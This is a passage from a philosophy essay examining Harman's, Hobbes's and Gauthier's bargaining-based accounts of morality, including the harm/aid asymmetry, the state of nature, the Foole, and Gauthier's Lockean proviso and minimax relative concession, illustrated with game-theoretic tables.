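| Ban on harm only | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Ban on harm and limited aid | 3.5 | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| Ban on harm and full aid | 1 | 9 | 9 | strong party refuses |

If both parties would get nothing without an agreement, perhaps because constant fighting would ruin them, the Nash bargaining solution is the ban on harm with limited aid. The strong party would do slightly better with the ban alone, but it needs the weak party's consent, and giving up half a unit gives the weak party two more. Full aid would require the strong party to give up too much.

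Now suppose the strong party can protect its property and would still get 3 without an agreement. The ban on harm gives it a gain of only 1, and limited aid would halve that gain. The ban alone has the largest product of gains, at 1 × 4 = 4, compared with 0.5 × 6 = 3 for limited aid. Full aid would leave the strong party worse off than having no agreement. If the parties must choose one of these three rules, the solution switches from limited aid to the ban alone once the strong party's fallback rises above 2.5.

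If we could compare the two parties' units, full aid would produce the largest total, at 10, compared with 9.5 for limited aid and 8 for the ban alone. A utilitarian would then choose full aid, but the bargainers don't choose it in either case.

The model also helps with one of Lomasky's objections. He thinks Harman's argument leaves no room for any duty of aid, because the rich would reject even a weak duty of charity, under which they would often have to give and would hardly ever receive. They would indeed reject it if the ban on harm were already secure and the parties then bargained separately over aid. Each party would have a fallback of 4, and the strong party would not agree to accept 3.5.

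The parties choose limited aid in the first case only because they bargain over it together with the ban. The weak party must therefore be able to make its restraint depend on getting some help, for example by threatening to steal or riot. Harman's account fits this, since he thinks each person's intentions depend on what others do. The strong could also accept limited aid without any threat. Even a rich person can fall into a river, and a rule that bystanders must throw a rope takes very little effort to follow. A duty of that kind could leave the strong better off than the ban alone, contrary to the numbers in the model.

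### Who is strong, and what counts as harm?

Harman groups the rich with the strong and the poor with the weak. Christopher New had already objected, as Lomasky reports, that some people are strong but poor and others are weak but rich. A strong, poor man has little to fear from a weak, rich one and could help himself to the other's property, so he has little reason to accept a ban on harm. If he could get 5 by plunder in the model, he would refuse all three rules, because the strong party gets at most 4 under any of them.

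Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, responds to Lomasky's criticisms and defends his grouping with the remark that "The rich can afford armies". Lomasky (1980) quotes this remark in his answer, *Relativism and Rights*. He agrees that wealth can buy strength, but points out that the poor are usually more numerous and that numbers are also a source of strength. Different political systems balance wealth and numbers differently.

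Both of these points concern the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without an agreement. Armies raise it for the rich, and the prospect of a revolt lowers it. Until someone estimates these outcomes, the theory is compatible with a generous duty of aid, a weak one or none at all. Harman could still be right about the general pattern. If he is, we should expect people to accept stronger duties of aid where the poor can organize and weaker ones where the rich can easily protect themselves. Experiments that vary people's bargaining power can test whether their moral judgments change with it.

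Without such tests, the theory's flexibility is a weakness. Harman says an implicit agreement can explain any feature of morality that utilitarians can, because considerations of utility may have influenced the agreement. He treats this as an advantage, but if the theory could have accommodated almost any moral code, it gets little support from fitting ours.

The meaning of "harm" is also open to bargaining. In his reply to Lomasky, Harman says that the duty not to harm covers only certain specific harms. If a shopkeeper raises his prices, his customers are worse off, but he has not harmed them in the relevant sense. Lomasky accepts this but thinks Harman then needs to explain why a bargain between rich and poor would prohibit the particular harms that actual societies prohibit. Sterba (2016), in *A Response to Jan Narveson*, argues that in conflicts between rich and poor, harm "cuts both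 ways". A hungry man who takes bread harms its owner, but an owner who keeps the man away from surplus bread may be harming him. If so, whether everyone gains from a ban on harm depends on which harms it covers. The rich might have gained both by keeping the duty of aid weak and by getting their own conduct classed as a failure to help rather than as harm.

Harman started with the doctor's case, but it causes more trouble for his view. Lomasky points out that rich and poor are about equally likely to get degenerative diseases, so differences of wealth don't explain why both would forbid the doctor to redistribute organs. Suppose six people know that five of them will need organs and one will be healthy, but not which one. Each has a one in six chance of surviving without the operation, and a five in six chance if they agree to let the doctor operate. People bargaining for their own survival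 therefore seem to have a strong reason to allow what nearly everyone thinks is wrong.

Harman could also appeal to a claim he takes from Hobbes, that you cannot sincerely intend now to let other people kill you later, because you know you would try to save yourself when the time came. This may show that the sixth patient never agreed to lie still, but not that the doctor does wrong by overpowering him. A bargainer could add that few people would dare to visit a hospital if doctors were allowed to do this. That is a good reason to reject the rule, but it doesn't depend on differences in wealth or strength.

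### Other explanations of the asymmetry

Lomasky thinks natural rights provide a better explanation. He works within a broad tradition going back to John Locke, in which each person has his own life to lead and rights protect him from interference. Harming someone interferes with how he leads his life, so a theory of this kind will include a strict ban on harm.

The bargain would not include a duty of aid as strong as the duty not to harm. The strength of a duty of aid depends on how large the benefit to the recipient must be, relative to the burden on the helper, before the duty applies. A weak duty applies only when the benefit is much larger than the burden, as when you can save someone's life by making a phone call. The strongest duty Lomasky considers applies even when the two are nearly equal. Someone under that duty would be permanently on call, because she could nearly always advance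 somebody else's projects by setting back her own about as much.

Lomasky notices that a ban on harm also interferes with people's plans, since some goals can be reached only by hurting others. He answers that you can plan your life to avoid violating someone's rights, because there is a limited number of ways to do so. Being in a position to help depends on what other people want and do, so you cannot plan to avoid it. He also argues that if everyone has as much reason to promote your goals as you do, and you have as much reason to promote theirs, it is hard to see in what sense any goal is still yours.

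An error theorist can't accept natural rights, but she can use the point about planning, because self-interested people also care about being able to plan. That concern would give people of equal power a reason to combine a strict ban on harm with a limited duty of aid. Without it, they might have agreed on a strong duty of aid, since each could expect to receive about as much help as they gave and to gain more from receiving it than they lost by giving it. An agreement could therefore explain the asymmetry even if the rich had never forced anything on the poor.

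Robert Coburn proposed a biological explanation. Natural selection may have favoured people who are strongly disposed to avoid harming others but only weakly disposed to help them. Coburn offered no direct evidence for this. Lomasky says the explanation need not compete with Harman's, because inherited dispositions could lead people to bargain their way to these rules. The two would conflict only if we would have the same attitudes without any bargaining.

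In his 1980 essay, Harman went further and claimed that moral relativism is the only plausible foundation for natural rights. Lomasky replied that relativism and natural rights are incompatible. Harman had defined natural rights as rights that people have simply because they are people, but on his own theory, people have rights because of an agreement and only in relation to it.

Lomasky considers whether Harman could mean that any group, whatever its circumstances, would agree to respect certain claims. He answers that everyone would then already have reason to accept those claims, so the bargaining would be redundant. This second answer overlooks that Ann may have good reason to accept a ban on harm if Ben will keep it, but no reason to keep it on her own. The agreement would then still serve a purpose. Lomasky's first point stands, however, because a right that depends on an agreement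 is not one that people have simply by being people.

### Does the explanation undermine the belief?

Suppose Harman is right that we think harming is worse than failing to help because the poor could not get better terms. Lomasky thinks that anyone who learned this would become less confident that harming really is worse, because her belief would have come from the stubbornness of the rich and not from anything about harm itself. Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false. Lomasky agreed, but accused Harman of arguing in a circle. Harman had offered relativism as the best explanation of our moral intuitions, so he could not then assume relativism is true in order to dismiss the intuitions that conflict with it.

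Harman's better reply is that people can criticize one part of an agreement by appealing to other parts. Most of us also accept that terms forced on people in a weak position are unfair. If we found out that the limits on our duty to help were terms of this kind, we would have a reason to strengthen the duty without needing moral facts that existed before the agreement. The explanation could then undermine the belief even if relativism is true.

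This kind of criticism works only for people who accept the principle it appeals to. Harman describes two societies with hereditary slavery. In the first, the masters' other principles already count against slavery, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. If someone exposes the myth, the masters have reason, by their own standards, to free their slaves. In the second society, none of the masters' principles counts against slavery. Harman thinks this is unlikely, because treating people differently according to whether they were born slave or free is arbitrary, which gives the masters some reason to change. But habit and self-interest could outweigh that reason, and he allows that the masters might not have sufficient reason to change their agreement until the slaves organize and threaten to rebel.

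## Hobbes: agreement among rough equals

Harman's explanation of our duties relies on differences in strength. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes instead assumed that people are so nearly equal in strength that nobody is safe from anybody else. He argued that everyone therefore has reason to agree on terms of peace and to set up a ruler who can enforce them.

### The state of nature

Hobbes describes the state of nature, the condition of people with no common power over them, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery". He admits that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but he thinks the differences are too small to make anyone safe. The weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in practical judgment, and jokes that the best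 sign of this is that everyone is content with his own share.

People who are roughly equal in ability have roughly equal hopes, so two people who want the same thing may both think it worth fighting for. Hobbes calls this competition. A man who plants a field can expect others to band together to take it and perhaps kill him, and whoever takes it is then in the same danger. The resulting distrust, which Hobbes calls diffidence, is a second cause of conflict. Since anyone might attack, the safest course is to strike first. Even people who would be content with what they have must do this, because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake and will eventually overrun anyone who only defends himself.

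The third cause is glory. People want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and they will fight over a word or a smile that suggests otherwise. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, argues that fighting over such slights is more sensible than it looks, because a reputation for hitting back deters attackers where there are no police.

Hobbes calls it war whenever people know that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During such a war nobody farms, builds or trades, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He asks readers who doubt this why they lock their doors at night, and their chests even against their own children and servants, when there are laws and armed officers to protect them. He does not believe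 the whole world was ever in this condition at once, but he thinks civil wars come close to it.

The argument needs only a little scarcity. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that it is enough if people sometimes compete for things they each need to survive. Fear of those occasions makes people dangerous to one another the rest of the time. It also makes goods scarcer, since few people will plant what someone else is likely to harvest.

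### Rules for staying alive

Hobbes says that nothing is unjust in the state of nature. He defines injustice as breaking a covenant, an agreement in which at least one party trusts the other to do something later, and he thinks such agreements are rarely valid where nobody can enforce them. He also holds that "good" and "evil" are names for what people want and what they want to avoid. An error theorist could accept most of this, but Hobbes, unlike an error theorist, thinks it is plainly true that some acts are unjust once there are valid covenants to break.

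People in the state of nature fear death and want a comfortable life, so they have reason to look for a way out. Hobbes uses the term "laws of nature" for the rules that would get them out. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he defines such a law as a general rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a person to do what would destroy his own life. The first law is to seek peace wherever there is hope of getting it. The second is to give up your right to everything if others will do the same, and to keep only as much liberty against them as you would let them keep against you.

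The third law is to keep covenants, and Hobbes derives more than a dozen others in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*. One is that people should be grateful for gifts, because nobody will start helping anyone if givers come to regret their generosity. He concedes that "laws" is the wrong word for these rules unless we think of them as God's commands. Otherwise they are conclusions about what keeps people alive, and their "ought" is prudential, a kind most error theorists accept.

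This explains why the laws have an exception that moral rules usually lack. The laws always require a person to want peace, but they require him to act peacefully only when others will too. Hobbes says that someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others".

### Why covenants need a sovereign

If Ann and Ben agree in the state of nature to help each other with the harvest, whoever helps first has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes concludes that any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void. Mackie later proposed a sense of honour as part of the solution. Hobbes knew that some people are too proud to break their word, but he thought them too rare to count on, especially among those who pursue wealth or power.

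In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes considers whether people could protect themselves without a ruler. A small alliance is not enough, because a few extra men on the other side would decide the fight. A large crowd will disagree about how to use its strength, and even if it unites against an enemy, it will break up after the victory. Hobbes thinks bees and ants can live together without government because they don't compete for honour and what is good for each is also good for the hive or nest.

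Hobbes's solution is for everyone to covenant with everyone else to hand over the right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, the sovereign. The sovereign can then use their combined strength to punish anyone who breaks a covenant by more than they gain from breaking it. In the card game from the first section, a penalty of 3 points for defecting would be enough. If Ben cooperates, Ann would get 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If Ben defects, she would get 0 by cooperating and −2 by defecting.

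Hobbes thought the sovereign's power had to be absolute. The philosopher Jean Hampton called this an "alienation contract", because the subjects give away their right to settle their own disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a contractarian who starts from a bad enough situation may end up justifying totalitarian rule. Hobbes accepted that people might fear such power, but thought perpetual war was much worse.

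### The Foole

Suppose Ben has helped Ann with her harvest, and she would now do better by staying at home than by helping him with his. Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks she then has no reason to help. The Foole agrees that people would call staying at home injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the prize, perhaps a seized kingdom, is so great that the winner no longer needs to fear other people's blame or power.

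Hobbes replies first that we should judge an action by what the person could foresee. A gamble that was likely to end in ruin does not become wise because it happened to succeed. He then argues that nobody can survive in the state of nature without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him, so an alliance will admit or keep him only by mistake, and he can't reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes. Hobbes adds that an attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and that if it succeeds, others will learn from it to try the same thing.

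This reply applies only when the other party has already performed or when someone can compel both parties, so Hobbes is not telling Ann to go first. Even so, he seems to assume that the Foole's policy will become known, and a careful Foole would keep it to himself. Ann, for example, might stay at home and claim to be ill.

Hobbes could answer that being cast out is so dangerous that even a small risk of discovery is not worth taking. If Ann would gain 3 by cheating and lose 100 by being cast out, she should keep her word unless the chance of discovery is below 3 per cent. But if life became safer and she would lose only 10 by being cast out, she would do better to cheat whenever that chance was below 30 per cent. The reply is therefore most convincing where life is most dangerous. Gauthier later tried to give an answer that depends less on the risk of discovery, by asking which dispositions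 it is rational to have.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

John Rawls and, in his early work, Gauthier took the state of nature to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking pays even against someone who is certain to stay peaceful. Critics object that many of Hobbes's people would gladly live in peace if they could be sure of their neighbours. Piirimäe adds that the reply to the Foole rules out prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If it is rational to keep a covenant that the other party has kept, then mutual peace must be better for you than attacking someone peaceful. These preferences produce what game theorists call an assurance game:

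| | Ben keeps the peace | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the peace | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Ann attacks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Peace and war are both equilibria here, since each person does best by doing whatever the other does. Both people prefer peace, so it may seem puzzling that Hobbes expected war.

Fear of death is one explanation of why a little distrust is enough for war. Piirimäe's numbers only rank the outcomes, but suppose we treat them as measures of how good each outcome is. Ann should then keep the peace as long as she thinks Ben is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If we lower her payoff for being attacked while peaceful from 1 to −20, because she might be killed, she should attack once she thinks the chance is above 1 in 23. Eggers thinks that Hobbes's people would go further and choose whatever rules out the worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Hobbes does not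 need them to be so cautious, because even people who weigh the chances would attack at a small risk of being attacked.

The distrust comes from people who enjoy conquest. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who developed his own Hobbesian theory, called them "dominators" and everyone else "moderates". According to *Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (Dodds and Shoemaker 2002), two dominators who meet are in a prisoner's dilemma, and two moderates are in an assurance game. When a dominator meets a moderate, the dominator will attack regardless, so the moderate should attack too. If one person in 20 is a dominator and Ann can't tell who they are, her risk is already above 1 in 23, so she will attack a stranger even though 19 out of 20 strangers would have preferred peace. The other moderates can reason the same way about her. *War or peace?* (Vanderschraaf 2006) models people who learn from repeated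 encounters and finds that a small percentage of dominators can be enough to cause general war, although some starting conditions lead to peace.

Schaefer and Sohn (2021) argue in *Unravelling into war* that war could break out even without dominators. In their model, people care to different degrees about having more than others, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. Piirimäe similarly suggests that glory can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann gives equal weight to her own payoff and to her lead over Ben. Under mutual peace, her payoff is 4 and she has no lead, so peace is worth 2 to her. If she attacks a peaceful Ben, her payoff is 3 and her lead is 2, so attacking is worth 2.5. With these payoffs, she prefers attacking once her lead has more than a third of the weight. However, the calculation subtracts Ben's payoff from Ann's, which is not a valid operation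 on utilities like Nash's.

Kavka and Hampton studied the prisoner's dilemma as a game that people play repeatedly, so that someone who cheats today may lose others' cooperation later. If everyone knows which round is the last, they will cheat in it, and then they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If nobody knows when the game will end, cooperation can be rational, which again makes the war hard to explain. Hampton explained the war by arguing that some people are too short-sighted to see that they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn object that fighting would then break out only when foolish people were involved, whereas Hobbes thought it reasonable to attack when you can't tell whom you are facing.

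Hampton also argued that whatever causes the war should prevent the contract from ending it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if greed and fear cause the war, people will still be greedy and afraid after contracting. If they fight because each does better by defecting, each will also do better by breaking the contract. A sovereign can solve this by punishing people who break it, but people have to keep the covenant that creates the sovereign before anyone can punish them. Eggers replies that Hobbes doesn't need to show how people could escape from the state of nature, because his readers already had a government and only needed to see why they should not risk losing it. This is a good defence of Hobbes's case for obedience, but it doesn't help a contractarian who wants to explain how people without rules could agree on some. The assurance reading is more promising for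 that purpose, since moderates who can recognize one another need only enough trust to begin.

### When one party is much stronger

Rough equality gives even the strongest person a reason to want peace, because others could kill him in his sleep. It also affects the terms of peace. Hobbes's ninth law of nature is that everyone should acknowledge others as his equals, and from it he derives a rule that nobody should demand a right he would refuse to others. Hobbes believed that people are equal by nature, but he noticed that his argument does not require it. People who *think* themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace has to offer them. In the state of nature, people also find out who is stronger only by fighting.

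None of this helps people who are much weaker and know it. According to Pomona College's notes on Hobbes, there would be no conflict if one side were simply dominant. The weak would have no hope of winning, and the strong, whether a conquering army or a sufficiently powerful AI system, would have little to fear from refusing equal terms. The reply to the Foole also fails here, since someone who can defend himself alone does not need allies. Moehler therefore lists as an assumption of Hobbesian moral theory that people are equal enough to threaten one another.

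Hobbes expected the weak to flee or submit. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he describes a defeated man who promises to obey the victor in return for his life and freedom from chains. The victor may then use his labour, his goods and even his children, and does him no injustice by killing him if he disobeys. Hobbes insists that the promise, not the victory, creates the obligation to obey. A captive who is kept in chains rather than trusted with his freedom owes his captor nothing, and may justly kill him and escape.

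Hobbes therefore had to hold that promises made out of fear are binding. A prisoner of war released to raise his ransom must pay it, and a weak prince must keep a bad peace with a strong one unless some new cause of fear arises. Even a man who promises money to a thief must pay unless the civil law releases him. A covenant can fail if one party later comes to fear that the other won't perform, but not because of the fear that led him to make it. Otherwise, Hobbes argues, no subject would have to obey any government, because people choose a sovereign out of fear of one another.

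Binding promises can help the person under threat, as they helped Ann with her harvest. A captor has more reason to spare a prisoner whose promise of ransom he can trust. But reliable promises of ransom also make taking prisoners more profitable, so people who do not yet know whether they will be captors or captives might prefer a rule that cancels such promises. Contractarians today usually forbid the use of force in making the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prudential reason that an agreement made under threat of violence leaves the threatened party no more secure than before.

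The conquered man's bargain nevertheless meets the definition of mutual advantage. His disagreement point (what he gets if there is no agreement) is death, so almost any terms leave him better off, and the victor gains a servant. To criticize those terms without a moral premise, a contractarian has to explain why a threat to kill should not count in setting the disagreement point.

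## Gauthier: what terms rational people would accept

Hobbes's conquered man is better off obeying than dead, but he would have been better off still if the victor had never come. David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher whose early work was on Hobbes, thought rational people would use this second comparison to set the starting point for an agreement. *Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier 1986) combines that starting point with a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation.

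Gauthier wanted to derive morality "from the non-moral premises of rational choice" (quoted by Margaret Moore). By morality he meant impartial constraints on the pursuit of one's own interests. The people in his theory want as much as they can get of whatever they value, and take no interest in how others fare. He expected even these people to accept rules about honesty, promises and gratitude, but he did not commit himself to justifying the rest of traditional morality. Gauthier (1983) said in *The Incompleat Egoist*, a pair of lectures that preceded the book, that traditional morality "may be no more than a ragbag of views".

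Rawls had also tried to connect justice with rational choice, by asking what principles people would choose if they did not know who they were. Gauthier objected that people who know nothing about themselves have nothing to bargain over, so Rawls had described one person's decision under uncertainty. Gauthier's own bargainers know their talents and interests, but he idealizes them in other ways. They choose principles before any society exists, when nobody has inherited a title or a fortune, and they all bargain equally well. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, finds the last assumption ad hoc. People's mental and physical abilities differ, and Gauthier wants those differences to affect the bargain, yet he makes everyone equally good at bargaining, the ability that matters most in it.

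### Why a perfect market would need no morality

In a perfectly competitive market, each buyer and seller takes prices as fixed and does whatever is best for himself. The outcome of their trading is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. A rule that restrained self-interest therefore could not benefit everyone, which is why Gauthier calls the perfect market a morally free zone.

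Most of life is not like this. Gauthier adapts an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin in which ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay. Each unit is worth $1 to each of the ten. If they all pay, each gets $10 worth of benefits for $5. But each person gets only $1 back from his own contribution, so he is $4 better off keeping his money, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody pays and each misses a gain of $5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Hardin called the back of the invisible hand, and Gauthier thinks morality is needed only in such situations.

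Gauthier accepted that the market is free of morality only after people have settled who owns what and have stopped robbing one another. As Lehning stresses, he held that rights are the starting point for both trade and agreement, not something people agree to.

### The Lockean proviso

John Locke thought that people could acquire unowned land by working it, provided that they left "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick took this condition to mean that nobody's acquisitions should leave others worse off. Gauthier turned it into a general rule for people who have not yet agreed to anything but hope to cooperate. His Lockean proviso forbids bettering your own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's.

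Applying the proviso takes two comparisons. Ann worsens Ben's situation if he ends up worse off than he would be in her absence. She betters her own through dealing with him if she ends up better off than she would be in *his* absence. If she steals his fish, she does both and violates the proviso. If she lives upstream and her waste kills his fish, she worsens his situation but gains nothing from his being there, because she would have dumped the waste even if he had never existed. So in Gauthier's view she has not taken advantage of him. If she merely lets him go hungry, she fails to better his situation but does not worsen it.

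Gauthier derives a set of rights from this rule. Ben could use his own body and abilities if Ann were absent, but she could not use them if he were absent, so she may not force him to work for her. If she takes a crop he has grown, she must compensate him fully. To defend private land, Gauthier imagines an island that several families use in common. One woman, Eve, wants part of it for her family alone. Because she can count on keeping the harvest, she farms more intensively and needs less land, so the others can be at least as well off on what remains. Enclosing her plot does not violate the proviso, but Gauthier thinks reopening it to everyone would.

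### Three ways to set the baseline

The proviso competes with two other accounts of what people bring to a bargain. The economist James M. Buchanan started from what he called the natural distribution. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) describes the simple world in which he introduced it, where a single scarce good falls from the sky onto two people in fixed amounts, and each can put effort into taking the other's share or guarding their own. The natural distribution is what each has once this contest settles. Both would gain by agreeing to stop, since they would save the effort of attack and defence, but the better thief starts the bargaining from a stronger position.

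The other rival is the threat point. Gauthier associates it with the economist John Harsanyi, and Torek associates it with Nash. Each party chooses whatever threat would most improve their terms, even if they would hurt themselves by carrying it out. This comes closest to the position of Hobbes's victor, who could kill a captive but would then lose a servant.

Suppose Ann and Ben can produce ten units together, and each could grow 2 alone. If Ann can seize everything Ben grows, the natural distribution is 4 and 0. Suppose she can also threaten to burn down his hut, which would cost her 1 and him 3. The Nash bargaining solution then gives these results, with numbers invented for illustration:

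| Baseline | Without agreement: Ann, Ben | With agreement: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean proviso | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Natural distribution | 4, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Threat point | 3, −3 | 8, 2 |

Ann would never burn the hut for its own sake, because she would have 3 afterwards instead of 4. The threat still gets her an extra unit, because a breakdown in bargaining would now hurt Ben much more than her.

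The proviso removes the advantages Ann gets from seizing and burning, but it does not make the parties equal. If she could grow 4 alone because she is a skilled farmer, and Ben could grow nothing, she would get 7, as she did by robbing him. Gauthier thinks this is right, and he accepts that his theory has no place for duties to people who can contribute nothing. He objects that Rawls would let the less talented take advantage of the more talented by making the talented work for whoever has least. Lehning replies that Rawls does let talented people earn more, as long as the arrangement also benefits the others, and that talents are worth little outside society anyway. The second point is awkward for Gauthier, because a surgeon or a singer living alone would have a very low baseline.

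### Masters and slaves

Gauthier uses a story about masters and slaves to show what is wrong with a coercive baseline. The masters pay for overseers, whips and chains, and the slaves suffer under them. The masters propose to give up the whips if the slaves will keep serving voluntarily, with everyone sharing the savings. Both sides would be better off than under slavery, and the slaves accept. Once they are free, they stop serving, because they had agreed only in order to get rid of the whips, which are now gone.

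Gauthier thinks the same would happen to any agreement that starts from seized goods. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes his summary: if you take what I have produced and then propose a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." According to Torek, Gauthier gives two reasons why Ben should not go on paying Ann after she has stopped robbing him. Her threat to start again is unreal, because both would lose if she did. And people who pay former predators encourage others to prey on them first and negotiate later.

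The second reason is a good one where there are many potential predators, but the first applies equally to Ben. Suppose Ann demands 7 and Ben insists on 5. Ann gets 5 if she gives way and 4 if she goes back to robbing him, so she should give way. But Ben gets 3 if he gives way and nothing if they go back to the old life, so he should give way too. Neither can credibly threaten to end the agreement over this difference, and the argument doesn't show that Ann must be the one to yield.

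The masters also made an obvious mistake in throwing away all their whips, and a more careful group would have kept some. In the summary of his chapter on the starting point, Gauthier says only that cooperation without the proviso "tends to be unstable" and depends on such things as ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. He adds that these undermine the equal rationality of persons on which an impartial morality depends. That is a reason to accept the proviso only for someone who already wants an impartial morality. A master with much better weapons may be content with the cooperation he has.

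### Does the proviso bring in the morality it was meant to derive?

Lehning likens what people bring to Gauthier's bargain to the contents of a knapsack, and points out that nobody has bargained over what goes into it. He finds this odd in a theory of morals by agreement. He proposes two agreements, first on rights and then on how to divide the benefits of cooperation.

Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher who builds on Gauthier, defends the proviso by arguing that a ban on making others worse off is the first thing people would agree to, so it needs no separate moral justification. His reasoning resembles Harman's, since he thinks everyone gains from such a ban but not from a general duty to help.

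Narveson's argument is the best defence of the proviso for an error theorist, and it works in some circumstances. If Ann has 4 in the natural distribution, she gains by giving up theft and splitting the ten units evenly. But she would gain more from the agreement that gives her 7, and Ben would still be better off than he was, so mutual advantage alone does not lead them to accept the proviso. And if she could get 6 by forcing Ben to work for her, she would refuse an even split because it would leave her worse off. The argument therefore requires something like Hobbes's assumption that nobody can rely on remaining dominant.

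Gauthier also argues from an ideal actor who knows that she will be a particular person with particular talents, but not which person. She would ban taking advantage, since she might turn out to be the one whose goods other people seize. Lehning thinks this argument and the argument from real bargainers both assume what they set out to prove. The ideal actor does show that the proviso is impartial in one sense. But the actual Ann knows who she is, and if she doesn't already care about impartiality, she can ask why she should be guided by someone who lacks that information.

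Moehler agrees with critics, among them Robert Goodin, that Gauthier's theory relies on substantial moral premises. If they are right, these premises still differ somewhat from those of ordinary morality. In *Providing for Rights*, Hubin and Lambeth (1988) imagine a cruel slave owner whose only neighbour is even crueller. Without the first owner, the neighbour would have owned all his slaves, and they would have been worse off. So the first owner has not worsened their situation in Gauthier's sense, and the proviso permits him to keep them. This is an awkward result for Gauthier, who supports the proviso with a story about slavery.

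Hubin and Lambeth also point out that the proviso allows Ann to avoid a small loss by imposing an enormous one on Ben. In other cases, they think it forbids too much. A bounty hunter who returns an offender to his victim makes a profit and leaves the offender worse off, but most people would see nothing wrong with that. Restricting the proviso to situations where nobody has yet done wrong might avoid this case, but the proviso would then be little help in deciding how to respond to wrongdoing.

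Torek objects that the proviso gives people wide freedom to use things but few rights to keep others from using them. Suppose Ann farms the better of two plots, which yields 6, and Ben farms the other, which yields 4. If she had not been there, he would have farmed the better plot and had 6. He now takes 2 units of her crop without paying. This makes her worse off, but it only brings him back up to 6, so he has not bettered his situation through dealing with her, and the proviso lets him keep the 2 units. Torek also thinks that the defence of Eve's plot confuses whether her neighbours in fact keep off the land with whether they ought to.

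The proviso also permits some threats. In an example that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite published in 1955, a pianist and a trumpeter live on either side of a thin wall and have only the same hour free to practise. Each would most like to play alone. If that is impossible, the trumpeter would rather they both played than neither did, while the pianist would rather have silence. The trumpeter can therefore demand most of the evenings by threatening to play through the pianist's practice. Braithwaite's own solution gave him 27 evenings for every 16 that the pianist got. The proviso permits this threat, just as it permits the upstream polluter to harm people downstream. The trumpeter would have had every evening to himself if the pianist had lived elsewhere, so he cannot be bettering his situation through their interaction.

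### Minimax relative concession

Once the parties have a baseline, they still have to divide the gains. In Gauthier's account, each begins by claiming the most they could get without pushing anyone else below the baseline. These claims usually conflict, so somebody has to concede something. Because one person's units of utility are not comparable with another's, Gauthier measures each concession as a proportion of what that person stood to gain:

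relative concession = (claim − outcome) / (claim − baseline)

A person's relative concession ranges from 0, if they get their whole claim, to 1, if they get only the baseline. Changing the zero or the unit of their utility scale does not affect it. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

When Ann and Ben share ten units from a baseline of 2 each, both claim 8. If they split the units equally, each gives up 3 of a possible gain of 6, a relative concession of one half. If the baseline is instead 4 for Ann and 0 for Ben, Ann claims 10 and Ben claims 6, and each makes the same relative concession when Ann gets 7 and Ben gets 3. The Nash solution gives the same divisions, so the difference between the two outcomes comes from the baseline rather than the choice of rule.

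The rules give different results if one person's possibilities are more limited. Suppose the baseline is zero for both, their payoffs total at most 10, and Ben can get no more than 5, perhaps because he has no use for more. Ann claims 10 and Ben claims 5.

| Outcome: Ann, Ben | Ann's relative concession | Ben's relative concession | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0% | 25 |
| 6, 4 | 40% | 20% | 24 |
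| 6.67, 3.33 | 33% | 33% | 22.2 |
| 8, 2 | 20% | 60% | 16 |

The Nash solution gives Ann and Ben 5 each, which maximizes the product of their payoffs. Gauthier would object that Ann gives up half of what she could have had while Ben gives up nothing. Under his own rule, Ann gets 6.67 and Ben gets 3.33, so each concedes one third of the most they could have had. Any other division would make one of them concede more.

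### Would rational bargainers choose this rule?

Gauthier argues from the fact that the parties are equally rational. Each wants the best terms available and knows that the others do too, so nobody can expect others to accept worse terms than she would accept herself. If Ann would refuse to give up half of her possible gain, she can't reasonably expect Ben to give up half of his.

The argument is persuasive only if people should measure their sacrifices against their claims. Ann's claim is 10, which would leave Ben with nothing, and she has no prospect of getting it. Ben could reasonably ask why it should affect his share. If he could use more than 5 units, both rules would divide the ten units equally. The limit rules out only agreements that would have given him more than 5, which neither rule would have selected. Yet under Gauthier's rule, the limit reduces his share by 1.67 units. The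 rule therefore violates the last of Nash's axioms, that losing options nobody would have chosen should not change the result.

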